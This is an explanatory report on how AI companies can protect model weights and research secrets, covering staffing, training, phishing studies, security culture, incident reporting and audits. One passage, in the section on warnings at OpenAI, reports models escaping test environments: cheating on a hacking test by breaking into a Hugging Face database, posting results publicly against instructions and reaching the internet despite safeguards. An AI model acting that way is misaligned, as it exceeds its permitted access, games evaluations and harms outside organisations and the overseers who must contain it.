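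A custodian must accompany visitors and repair staff the whole time they are in a Red Zone, the hardened area around the protected network, and the company must log what they do. The custodian needs to understand the work, because someone who knows little about servers could watch a technician install a compromised part and notice nothing wrong.

The escort rule also applies to employees just below custodian level. This creates a problem for research because any office where people can use the protected network counts as a Red Zone. If 300 researchers work there and one custodian can watch ten of them, the company needs 30 custodians on escort duty. It could instead make all 300 researchers custodians, but that would defeat the aim of keeping the custodian group small.

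### Leaving for the day, on holiday or for good

At level 4, guards may search bags and clothing or use walk-through detectors when people leave a secure area. This should catch a laptop or a stack of printouts. A memory card smaller than a fingernail is much easier to hide, and searches cannot detect memorised ideas. Harold Martin, a contractor who worked for the National Security Agency, took secret papers and files home for about two decades before the FBI searched his house in 2016.

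Compulsory leave comes from banking. While an employee is away, a stand-in does their job and may discover wrongdoing that the employee had to keep hiding. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, had taken only a few days off in the previous year. The rule fails if the absent employee can still log in, or if the stand-in knows too little about the job to notice anything odd. It also does little to expose a theft that took one afternoon and needs no further concealment.

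Job rotation has the same purpose but can undermine compartments, because someone who moves through four teams learns the secrets of all four. A company can avoid much of this problem by rotating duties within a compartment. At level 5, moving between the most sensitive compartments is rare and may require a cooling-off period.

Rules on travel and contacts work best with honest staff. An employee who reports a suspicious approach can get advice, and is harder to blackmail over something the company already knows. A dishonest employee won't report it. Prosecutors alleged that Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, did not tell Google about his ties to two Chinese companies. Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as chief executive of one of them at an investor conference, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged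 with stealing AI technology*. A search of public sources might have revealed this sooner.

When someone leaves, the company should promptly cut off all access, collect its devices, confirm that no data remains in personal accounts and remind the person of their duty of confidentiality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put this procedure at level 2 because it is cheap and even amateurs can exploit former employees. The company should also review the person's recent activity, since a thief may copy files before resigning.

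These measures don't erase what a person knows, and a researcher may not realise that a familiar technique is a trade secret. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies there have to rely on confidentiality agreements. These are hard to enforce when the secret is an idea that someone could plausibly have had on their own.

### Is the protection worth the lost collaboration?

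Experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, which add little work. Staff start to notice the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole company operates. Rules for insights disrupt more work than rules for weights because they affect conversations, documents and travel, not just one set of files. The ban on working in more than one top compartment is especially hard for AI researchers, who often combine ideas from several areas.

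The atomic bomb project faced the same choice during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted strict compartments. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted that its scientists be free to discuss one another's work, and held regular meetings for that purpose. Many of them believed this helped them finish the bomb sooner. One of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Stricter compartments might not have stopped him, because his own job included work on how to detonate it.

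Whether strict rules are worthwhile depends on how much they slow research and how much a theft would help a rival. Suppose they slow a company by 10 per cent, or a little over a month a year, and a theft would bring its main rival six months closer. If a month of delay is as bad as a month of the rival's progress, the rules are worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by at least about 20 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a company that expects a determined state to target it, but not for one that faces only occasional thieves.

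The answer also depends on how long the secret will stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for only weeks before others discover them, while some last for years. They do not estimate the damage from particular thefts, and they leave each company to decide what to protect. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. This split would be a reasonable start, because it puts the heaviest restrictions on the few people who handle the weights and lets most researchers keep talking to each other.

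### How many people does a facility need?

Several kinds of staff apply these rules. A site security manager runs protection at the facility and, under *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, may also accredit it. Guards control the doors and respond to alarms. System administrators keep the machines running and manage access. Insider-risk analysts look for worrying patterns in entry records, travel and network activity. They work with personnel staff and lawyers before anyone acts on a suspicion. Testers try to break through the defences, and at level 4 of the insight scale, independent assessors test each compartment separately.

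Posts that need someone day and night are the most expensive to fill. Each must be covered for 8,760 hours a year. An employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours a year, but holidays, sickness and training leave about 1,750 at the post. Each post therefore needs about five employees, or ten if two people must be there at all times.

A small facility might look like this:

| Post, staffed day and night | People on duty | Employees needed |
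|---|---|---|
| Alarm and camera room | 1 | 5 |
| Entrance | 2 | 10 |
| Patrol and response | 2 | 10 |
| Custodians for the weight enclave | 2 | 10 |
| Network and insider-risk monitoring | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 40 |

At $150,000 each, including benefits and overheads, these 40 people would cost $6 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The manager, testers, trainers and most administrators would work normal hours and are not included in these figures.

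The number of people with access may be a bigger problem than money. Three such sites would need 30 custodians, which would use up most of an access list limited to the low tens of people. A company could need fewer custodians if it locked the enclave at night and called in a pair only for repairs. Covering two posts for 40 hours a week takes about 2.4 full-time employees, so each site could have three custodians instead of ten. The equipment would then have to be reliable enough to run unattended.

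Recruitment has to start long before a facility opens. In 2024 a typical US top-secret clearance took about eight months, and new staff then need supervised training. Suppose a company needs 40 staff, and recruitment takes three months, vetting eight and training four. If it has four mentors who can each supervise two trainees at a time, it can train eight people every four months, so training all 40 will take 20 months. The full team will be ready 31 months after recruitment starts.

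The SL5 Task Force's target is for a company to be able to switch to level 5, the top security level, within six months of deciding to. To meet it, the company in this example would have to start recruiting security staff about two years before that decision and keep replacing those who leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 5 to take the longest to prepare for, partly because companies may need government help with vetting and would have to reorganise their research teams.

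### Learning to work in containment

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses train staff in stages. In 2008 the directors of most North American Biosafety Level 4 laboratories agreed that staff should learn the theory of containment, practise with the equipment and then work under a mentor before entering alone. They also wanted training records to expire so that staff could not rely indefinitely on old training. American rules for listed pathogens require laboratories to provide refresher training and exercise their emergency plans every year. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must also brief staff each year on recognising and reporting possible insider threats.

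The rules for nuclear plants are more exact. Federal rules in force in 2025 required reactor operators to take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam every two years. Guards with duties in an attack needed at least 40 hours of on-the-job training before starting those duties. After that, they had to take part in a tactical drill every quarter, and in a mock attack and weapons requalification every year.

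This training requires people to show that they can do the job. A signed attendance sheet doesn't prove that, as guards at Oak Ridge had signed for combat training they never received. An AI company could also train new administrators in stages. They could first practise in an enclave that holds a worthless model, then rehearse rare events with their mentors, such as the failure of a drive that contains weights or a colleague asking to skip the second approval.

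The known training at AI companies is mostly about spies. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes sessions at OpenAI, citing people familiar with them. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. Trainers also warn that outsiders may offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce staff. They tell employees not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited a cleaner. Employees get frequent reminders, including on the company's chat system. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

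### Does awareness training change behaviour?

The best evidence on staff training comes from studies of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get a password or install malicious software. Researchers can send harmless imitations to thousands of employees and count how many click.

In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues published a trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. They sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months and gave some form of training to most of those who clicked. Trained staff fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. People who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who finished an interactive lesson did better later, but this may be because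 careful people are more likely to finish a lesson.

Training did similarly poorly in two other large studies. In a 2025 experiment with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, it had no significant effect on whether people clicked on fake emails or reported them. How convincing the email was mattered much more. The click rate was 7 per cent for fakes that were easy to spot and 15 per cent for hard ones. A team at ETH Zurich followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and reported in 2022 that voluntary training after a failed test made people more likely to fall for later ones. But the team also found that employees' reports could help a company detect a new attack quickly.

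Making staff slightly less likely to click on phishing messages gives little protection when an attacker needs only one success. Suppose 30 people can reach the weights and each has a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a convincing phishing message. The chance that at least one of them clicks is about 96 per cent. Cutting each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers that to about 93 per cent.

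Physical security keys can do better against phishing, because a thief who steals a password can't log in without the key. Google began requiring staff to use them in early 2017, and in 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since.

There is no such device for a conversation at a playground, and click rates may be a poor guide to how people behave there. Experiments at the University of Twente in the Netherlands are closer to that situation. When researchers asked university staff for their office keys, about 63 per cent of those who had received no warning handed them over, compared with 37 per cent of those who had seen a short awareness campaign. In a later test, callers tried to persuade 48 employees to install software from an untrusted website. About 46 per cent of unwarned staff complied, compared with 9 per cent of those warned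 a week earlier and 55 per cent of those warned two weeks earlier.

The telephone experiment was very small, so its figures are rough, but it suggests that warnings can work face to face or by phone and that people soon forget them. This supports frequent reminders like OpenAI's over a yearly course. Neither experiment tested people against a professional willing to spend months befriending them.

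### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

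The recorder had been in the room for about two days, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that a routine check revealed it. The room had no camera at the time. According to the criminal complaint described in KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras elsewhere had shown Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it.

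OpenAI then installed a camera in the room. The complaint alleges that on 5 October the camera showed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room and found a similar recorder. Prosecutors also say someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build and hide such a device. The hardware sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from its memory card.

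On 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations made throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Finding the hidden device within two days of its installation was a good result, but if the installation date and the prosecutors' claim are both right, most of the recordings came from another device or an earlier visit, which the checks missed for weeks.

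Other possible warning signs came from ordinary office systems. Prosecutors say Alfozan asked an internal tool where company leaders met, and repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding and productivity assistant, about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. An assistant that can search calendars and messages across a company may weaken need-to-know rules without anyone breaking into a system. It also keeps a record of the questions, which analysts could check for employees who are unusually interested in other people's meetings.

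Two months before the discovery, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had listed hidden recorders in conference rooms among the routes that matter particularly for stealing insights. Their level 4 rules would have helped, since they ban outside devices from secure areas and control who can enter the most sensitive ones. A rule on reporting travel would have been less useful. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan's lawyers said he had travelled back and forth to Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, but a log of those trips could not have shown whether he was visiting family or meeting officials who wanted secrets.

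Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government. His lawyers deny that he had any covert ties to it and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. The indictment of 27 October covers only the interception of conversations, not espionage or theft of trade secrets (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

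In mid-November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At a hearing on 24 November, they said they had since found trade-secret material on the defendant's computer. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

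## Does organisational culture decide whether the rules are kept?

An engineer might not read a colleague's request to move weights before approving it, or might hold a secure door open for someone whose hands are full. Managers cannot watch staff all the time. Security culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine whether people follow the rules when nobody is watching. Nuclear agencies try to measure it, and researchers who study industrial accidents have argued since the 1980s about how much a good culture can achieve.

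### What nuclear assessors look for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on protecting nuclear material. Its 2017 *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* describes a model based on the beliefs that a credible threat exists and that security is important. Someone who holds neither belief will treat a locked door as a nuisance. The model builds on these beliefs with general principles, such as leadership and professionalism, and then 30 characteristics that an assessor can look for.

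| Part of the model | What the IAEA includes | A possible example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A credible threat exists; security is important | Researchers accept that a foreign state may want their work |
| Management systems (17 characteristics) | Clear roles, maintenance, drills, record keeping and others | A named person has to repair a broken network monitor |
| Leadership behaviour (8) | Expectations, decision-making, oversight, involvement of staff and others | Managers delay a test because the monitoring isn't ready |
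| Staff behaviour (5) | Professional conduct, accountability, following procedures, teamwork, vigilance | A custodian refuses to approve a transfer without checking it |

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the IAEA describes each characteristic through indicators, which are specific statements that staff can agree with or an observer can check. Gariazzo (2019), in *Nuclear Security Culture Self Assessment Tools*, counted 120 indicators in the IAEA's 2008 guide and 300 in a draft of the later one. A longer list is more thorough, but the IAEA warns that indicators cannot reveal underlying attitudes.

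A self-assessment has six stages. Senior managers announce it and set up a team from several departments. The team then plans the work, collects and analyses data, rates the results and discusses them with managers, who draw up an action plan. The only ratings are green, yellow and red, because the agency thinks that precise scores could mislead.

The team uses anonymous surveys, which reach many people cheaply and give a baseline for later years, and interviews and group discussions, which help to explain the answers. It also checks policies and incident reports for recurring faults, and watches drills, training and meetings. If staff write that they always challenge strangers but an observer sees them holding doors open, the observer's notes deserve more weight. The IAEA adds that older records of observations are often more reliable than those made during a well-publicised assessment,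 presumably because people behave better when they know assessors are around.

A site's average score can hide low scores from the people who matter most. If 970 employees rate security 4.2 out of 5 on average and the 30 who can reach the weights rate it 2.5, the overall average is still about 4.1. The agency tells assessors to look for such subcultures, particularly a gap between security staff and other employees, who may think security is not their job.

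Honest survey answers are also hard to get from small groups. The IAEA considers voluntary participation and confidentiality essential for frank replies, but in a compartment of four researchers, a manager could probably guess who wrote a critical comment. An outside assessor could combine the answers of several compartments before managers see them. However, the IAEA expects most nuclear sites to prefer assessing themselves because of secrecy, and it accepts that staff who assess their own employer are likely to be somewhat biased.

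### Can careful staff prevent every accident?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves operators little time to step in. Perrow thought that in a system with both, small faults would sometimes combine into a disaster however careful the staff were. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common.

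Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage both complexity and tight coupling well. Complex systems need operators who are free to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tightly coupled systems need operators who follow central orders exactly, because there is no time to discuss alternatives.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do dangerous work every day and very rarely have serious accidents. The group studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and aircraft carriers, and the psychologist Karl Weick developed their ideas further. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they identified, which include backup channels for communication and decisions, constant training, learning from near misses and giving authority to the people closest to a danger.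 In a crisis, expertise matters more than rank in these organisations. One of Weick's examples is a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the planes already in the air to land elsewhere while they searched for the tool, and the next day the ship's officers commended the sailor in a formal ceremony.

The two views lead to different advice for an AI facility, though a company can follow both. Someone who agrees with Perrow would change the design to give people time to notice mistakes. The cap on outgoing data does this by slowing a theft enough that one bad approval may still be reversible. Someone who agrees with the Berkeley group would work on habits, such as rehearsing rare failures and thanking people who admit mistakes.

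Deference to expertise needs adapting where some experts might be thieves. An aircraft carrier can let any sailor stop a landing because stopping one does little harm and doesn't help an enemy. An AI company could likewise let any engineer halt a transfer of weights, but still require two people to start one.

### A bear at the fence

Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they should have been an easy case for the high-reliability view. There had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation, according to lecture slides from the Brazilian university UNESP. The armed forces also had strict discipline, large budgets and strong reasons to be careful.

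Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring fault caused it to sound the order to launch nuclear-armed fighters instead. The pilots were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

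Sagan began his research believing that the risk of a serious accident was remote, but came to think that luck had prevented disasters. The UNESP slides give four reasons why he became more pessimistic than Perrow: the harmful effects of discipline, conflicts of interest, obstacles to learning and the difficulty of measuring safety. The last two reinforce each other, since an organisation that can't measure its safety can easily credit its own skill when it has avoided accidents by luck.

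Sagan's later essay *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, describes one such conflict of interest. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories designed safer weapons and spent years persuading the Pentagon to adopt them. Senior Air Force officials often resisted because they feared the changes would make their forces less ready to fight. AI companies have a similar conflict when a safeguard would delay a release.

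La Porte replied in 1994 that the Berkeley group had described how certain organisations worked and had never claimed they could be free of failure. A close call can also be read as either a failure or a success. At Volk Field the warning system failed, but a person noticed in time and acted without waiting for orders, as high-reliability researchers would hope. Neither side has said how many failures, or what kind, would prove it wrong, so collecting incidents cannot settle the dispute.

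Later critics found faults in both theories. Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. Le Coze (2015) notes in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons* that critics have found Perrow's emphasis on technology too narrow to explain social causes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

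Neither theory was designed to explain deliberate attacks. An aircraft carrier's crew gets feedback from thousands of landings, and it is guarding against accidents rather than an opponent trying to outwit it. An AI company may never find out that someone has copied its model, so its staff have far fewer chances to learn from small errors.

### How well do surveys predict accidents?

Statistical evidence avoids some of the problems of case studies. Researchers use the term "safety climate" for employees' views of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. They measure it with surveys and calculate how the answers correlate with injury figures. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship and a negative number means that workplaces with a better climate tend to have fewer injuries.

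Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled the results of many such studies in a meta-analysis. Of the factors they examined, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. But most of the studies did not follow workers over time, and many took both the climate score and the injury count from the same employees' answers. People who have just been hurt at work may rate their employer's safety poorly, so studies like these can't show whether the poor climate or the injuries came first.

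*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated the two possibilities by checking whether the injuries happened before or after the survey.

| What came first, and what followed | Studies' results pooled | Average correlation | Likely range across workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's climate, then injuries | 11 | −0.24 | −0.65 to 0.18 |
| Injuries, then group's climate | 10 | −0.29 | −0.66 to 0.08 |
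| Injuries, then individuals' own views | 32 | −0.16 | −0.39 to 0.07 |

A correlation of −0.24 is useful but modest. If climate scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of groups with a below-average climate will have above-average injuries, compared with 42 per cent of groups with an above-average climate. The range includes zero, so in some workplaces climate scores may not predict injuries at all.

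Injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but the difference is too small to rely on with so few studies. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the reverse, −0.33 for studies that surveyed staff first and −0.22 for those that counted earlier injuries. The influence probably runs both ways. Even a survey taken before the injuries doesn't prove that climate caused them, because a well-funded site may have both safer machines and more contented staff.

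Beus and colleagues also found that the surveys' predictions weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide. They found that, of the topics surveys cover, employees' views of management's commitment to safety were the most robust predictor of injuries.

Chemical plants are a closer comparison for a facility where the main concern is a rare disaster. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) matched survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational company with records of spills, fires and property damage from the year before and the year after the survey. Sites where staff agreed that they did a good job of routine housekeeping had fewer of the more serious spills in the following year (correlation −0.42). Prompt correction of safety problems also predicted fewer of these spills. Agreement that managers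 focused on process safety in audits predicted almost nothing.

This suggests asking staff about things they can see, such as unrepaired faults, rather than about their managers' priorities. However, seven of the 96 correlations in the table of results for spills were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about five. All seven were in the expected direction and four concerned housekeeping, so they are probably not all flukes, but the finding needs repeating elsewhere.

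Training seems to change what people know more than it changes results. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis of 157 studies, found that safety training had a large effect on learning (1.18 standard deviations) and a small one on organisational safety (0.20). The phishing trials described earlier also had disappointing results.

All of these studies concern safety, and there are hardly any comparable figures for security. Injuries are common enough to count, but even these counts are unreliable. A US government audit suggested that workers might fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. Thefts of model weights are far rarer, and some may never be discovered. A company can measure its security culture, but it can't yet show that a higher score means fewer thefts.

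### Fewer injuries and a fatal explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing fifteen people and injuring more than 170. At the urging of federal investigators, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety culture at all five of its American refineries.

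The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. A company prevents falls with handrails and careful habits, and explosions with inspections, working alarms and maintenance, so success at preventing one is little evidence of success at preventing the other. BP nevertheless took its substantial reduction in personal injuries as evidence that it had its major hazards under control.

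At an AI company, the equivalent of injury rates would be the share of staff who finish a security course or who click on fake phishing emails. These figures are easy to collect, but they can keep improving while a weight enclave's monitor is switched off. Better indicators of the risk of a major loss would include how many days a monitor was out of service, how many alerts nobody examined, and how many changes to test environments went live without a security review.

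The panel also found that Cherry Point, a refinery in Washington state, had a very open and trusting environment, but Texas City and two other refineries did not. Plant managers changed too often, and head office had overloaded staff with well-meant initiatives. An AI company that answers every incident with a new set of rules could overload its staff in the same way. The panel found that people at all five sites, including Cherry Point, had sometimes tolerated serious departures from safe practice.

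The panel's evidence is limited as an account of the explosion because the panel had no mandate to investigate the cause and concentrated on weaknesses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the cause, blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of BP. The Board called for a better system for reporting incidents and new indicators of safety performance. Investigators who expect culture to matter may be quick to find fault with it after a disaster, and by the 1990s many expected it to matter. Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* mentions a 1997 symposium on corporate culture and transport safety that drew some 550 delegates.

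An organisation may also hear about another's failure without learning from it. The Department of Energy (2007) sent the panel's lessons to its own facilities, including Y-12, where broken cameras helped three trespassers reach a uranium building five years later.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented dispute about security culture at an AI company is the one at OpenAI. According to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV in autumn 2026, some employees had been raising concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

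They complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They also said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or isolated environments, where researchers test new models, and that employees often changed these tools without anyone checking whether the changes had made them less secure.

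Two employees also emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) in The New York Times. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards.

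Months later, some of OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models without their usual safeguards had cheated on a test of hacking skills by breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts that OpenAI had also withdrawn an unreleased model that posted test results on a public website against instructions. OpenAI disclosed that incident at least ten weeks after it happened. Frenkel and colleagues count about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems attacked or tried to breach other organisations, or misbehaved in other ways. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported that models escaped from tests.

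OpenAI disputes that it has neglected security. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls and does not keep model weights in the shared one. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesman told the Times that the company takes every security concern seriously but recognises a need to move faster. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

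The emails to executives are stronger evidence than most complaints that surface after an accident, because the Times saw them and they were sent before the escapes. But reporters are more likely to hear about warnings that managers ignored, and neither article shows how many others the company acted on. Better monitoring also might not have prevented the escapes. In September, OpenAI said that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet. But it also found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed, which supports the employees' complaint about monitoring.

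OpenAI's behaviour changed after the incidents. By late September it had paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a change will last once the company is under pressure to release its next model. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that competition was too intense for AI leaders to give up speed for security.

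People outside the company also had trouble getting its attention. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had broken into its systems. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. Its report made no progress until one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted friends at the company, so OpenAI could miss a similar warning from someone without contacts there.

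### Reporting a fault without giving away a secret

The rules that protect secrets at a secured facility also limit whom staff may tell about a problem. If 40 people can see a system and each has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a fault, the chance that at least one will do so is about 87 per cent. If compartments reduce the group to four, the chance falls to about 19 per cent. If one person in 1,000 is hostile, the same change lowers the chance that the group includes a hostile person from about 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A company that divides its staff in this way therefore needs to replace some of the lost scrutiny, for instance with a few thoroughly vetted reviewers who can enter several compartments.

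Employees may also fear for their jobs. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after a hacker broke into the company's internal messages. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He has said that the memo contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. Either way, colleagues who heard about this might hesitate to write to the board.

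Aviation has dealt with both problems for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could fly. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Two years later the United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more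 than two million reports, but reporting is voluntary, so they can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

AI companies could adopt much of this. A report that a monitor was off for three days and that the night shift noticed only by chance can help another company without revealing anything about a model. Protection for honest mistakes should exclude deliberate acts, so that an insider who copies a file is not protected by reporting it as an accident. Managers would also have to stop treating a low number of reports as an achievement, since staff can lower the number by keeping quiet.

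A shared collection of near misses would also help attackers, because it would list the weak points of several companies. Whoever ran it would need strong security and might have to hold back some reports until the companies had fixed the faults. American intelligence agencies face a similar problem with complaints about secret programmes. A 1998 law lets their employees go outside the chain of command without making a secret public. They can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress, whose members may see classified material.

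California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans AI companies from retaliating against certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to report such risks internally, and to give whoever reports one monthly updates on their response. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a technician who notices that an alarm has been off all week.

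## How is a facility inspected and tested?

Customers, insurers and governments cannot watch a facility every day, so they rely on four main kinds of evidence that its protections work. A written standard lists the protections a facility should have, and an audit checks that they exist. In a performance test, testers attack or exercise the protections to find out whether they work. Accreditation is a formal decision by a named authority that the facility may hold protected material.

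The cap on data leaving a weight enclave shows how these differ:

| Evidence | What it would involve for the cap | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | A rule that hardware must limit how fast data leaves | Whether anyone follows the rule |
| Audit | An auditor looks at the device, its settings and its repair records | A forgotten cable that bypasses the device |
| Performance test | Testers inside the enclave try to send out a large dummy file | Any route the testers did not try |
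| Accreditation | An official weighs the evidence and signs a decision to let the site operate | Anything that changes after the signature |

Companies often call a site "certified", which could refer to an audit, a test or an official's decision. A customer needs to know which it was and who carried it out.

### Checking a list of controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against 31 attack routes that are highly feasible for criminal gangs or insiders. It is closer to a compliance checklist than the security levels in RAND's 2024 study, which RAND did not intend as one. RAND designed the controls so that a company could adopt them in stages within six to 12 months.

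RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. Federal agencies use the catalogue, so many auditors know how to check its controls. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* draws on the same catalogue, which should make it easier for a company to switch between RAND's controls and the standard's.

Many of the catalogue's entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One entry requires regular reviews of the list of approved software but leaves the frequency open. A company can comply fully with either a yearly or a weekly schedule, as long as it keeps to the one it chose. Unless the standard fixes such values, auditors have to judge whether each organisation's choices are strict enough, as well as whether staff follow them.

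Overall scores can also mislead. A company with 257 of the 262 controls is 98 per cent compliant, but the five it lacks might all be needed to protect the same backup copy of the weights. An audit report should therefore list the missing controls and the attack routes they leave open.

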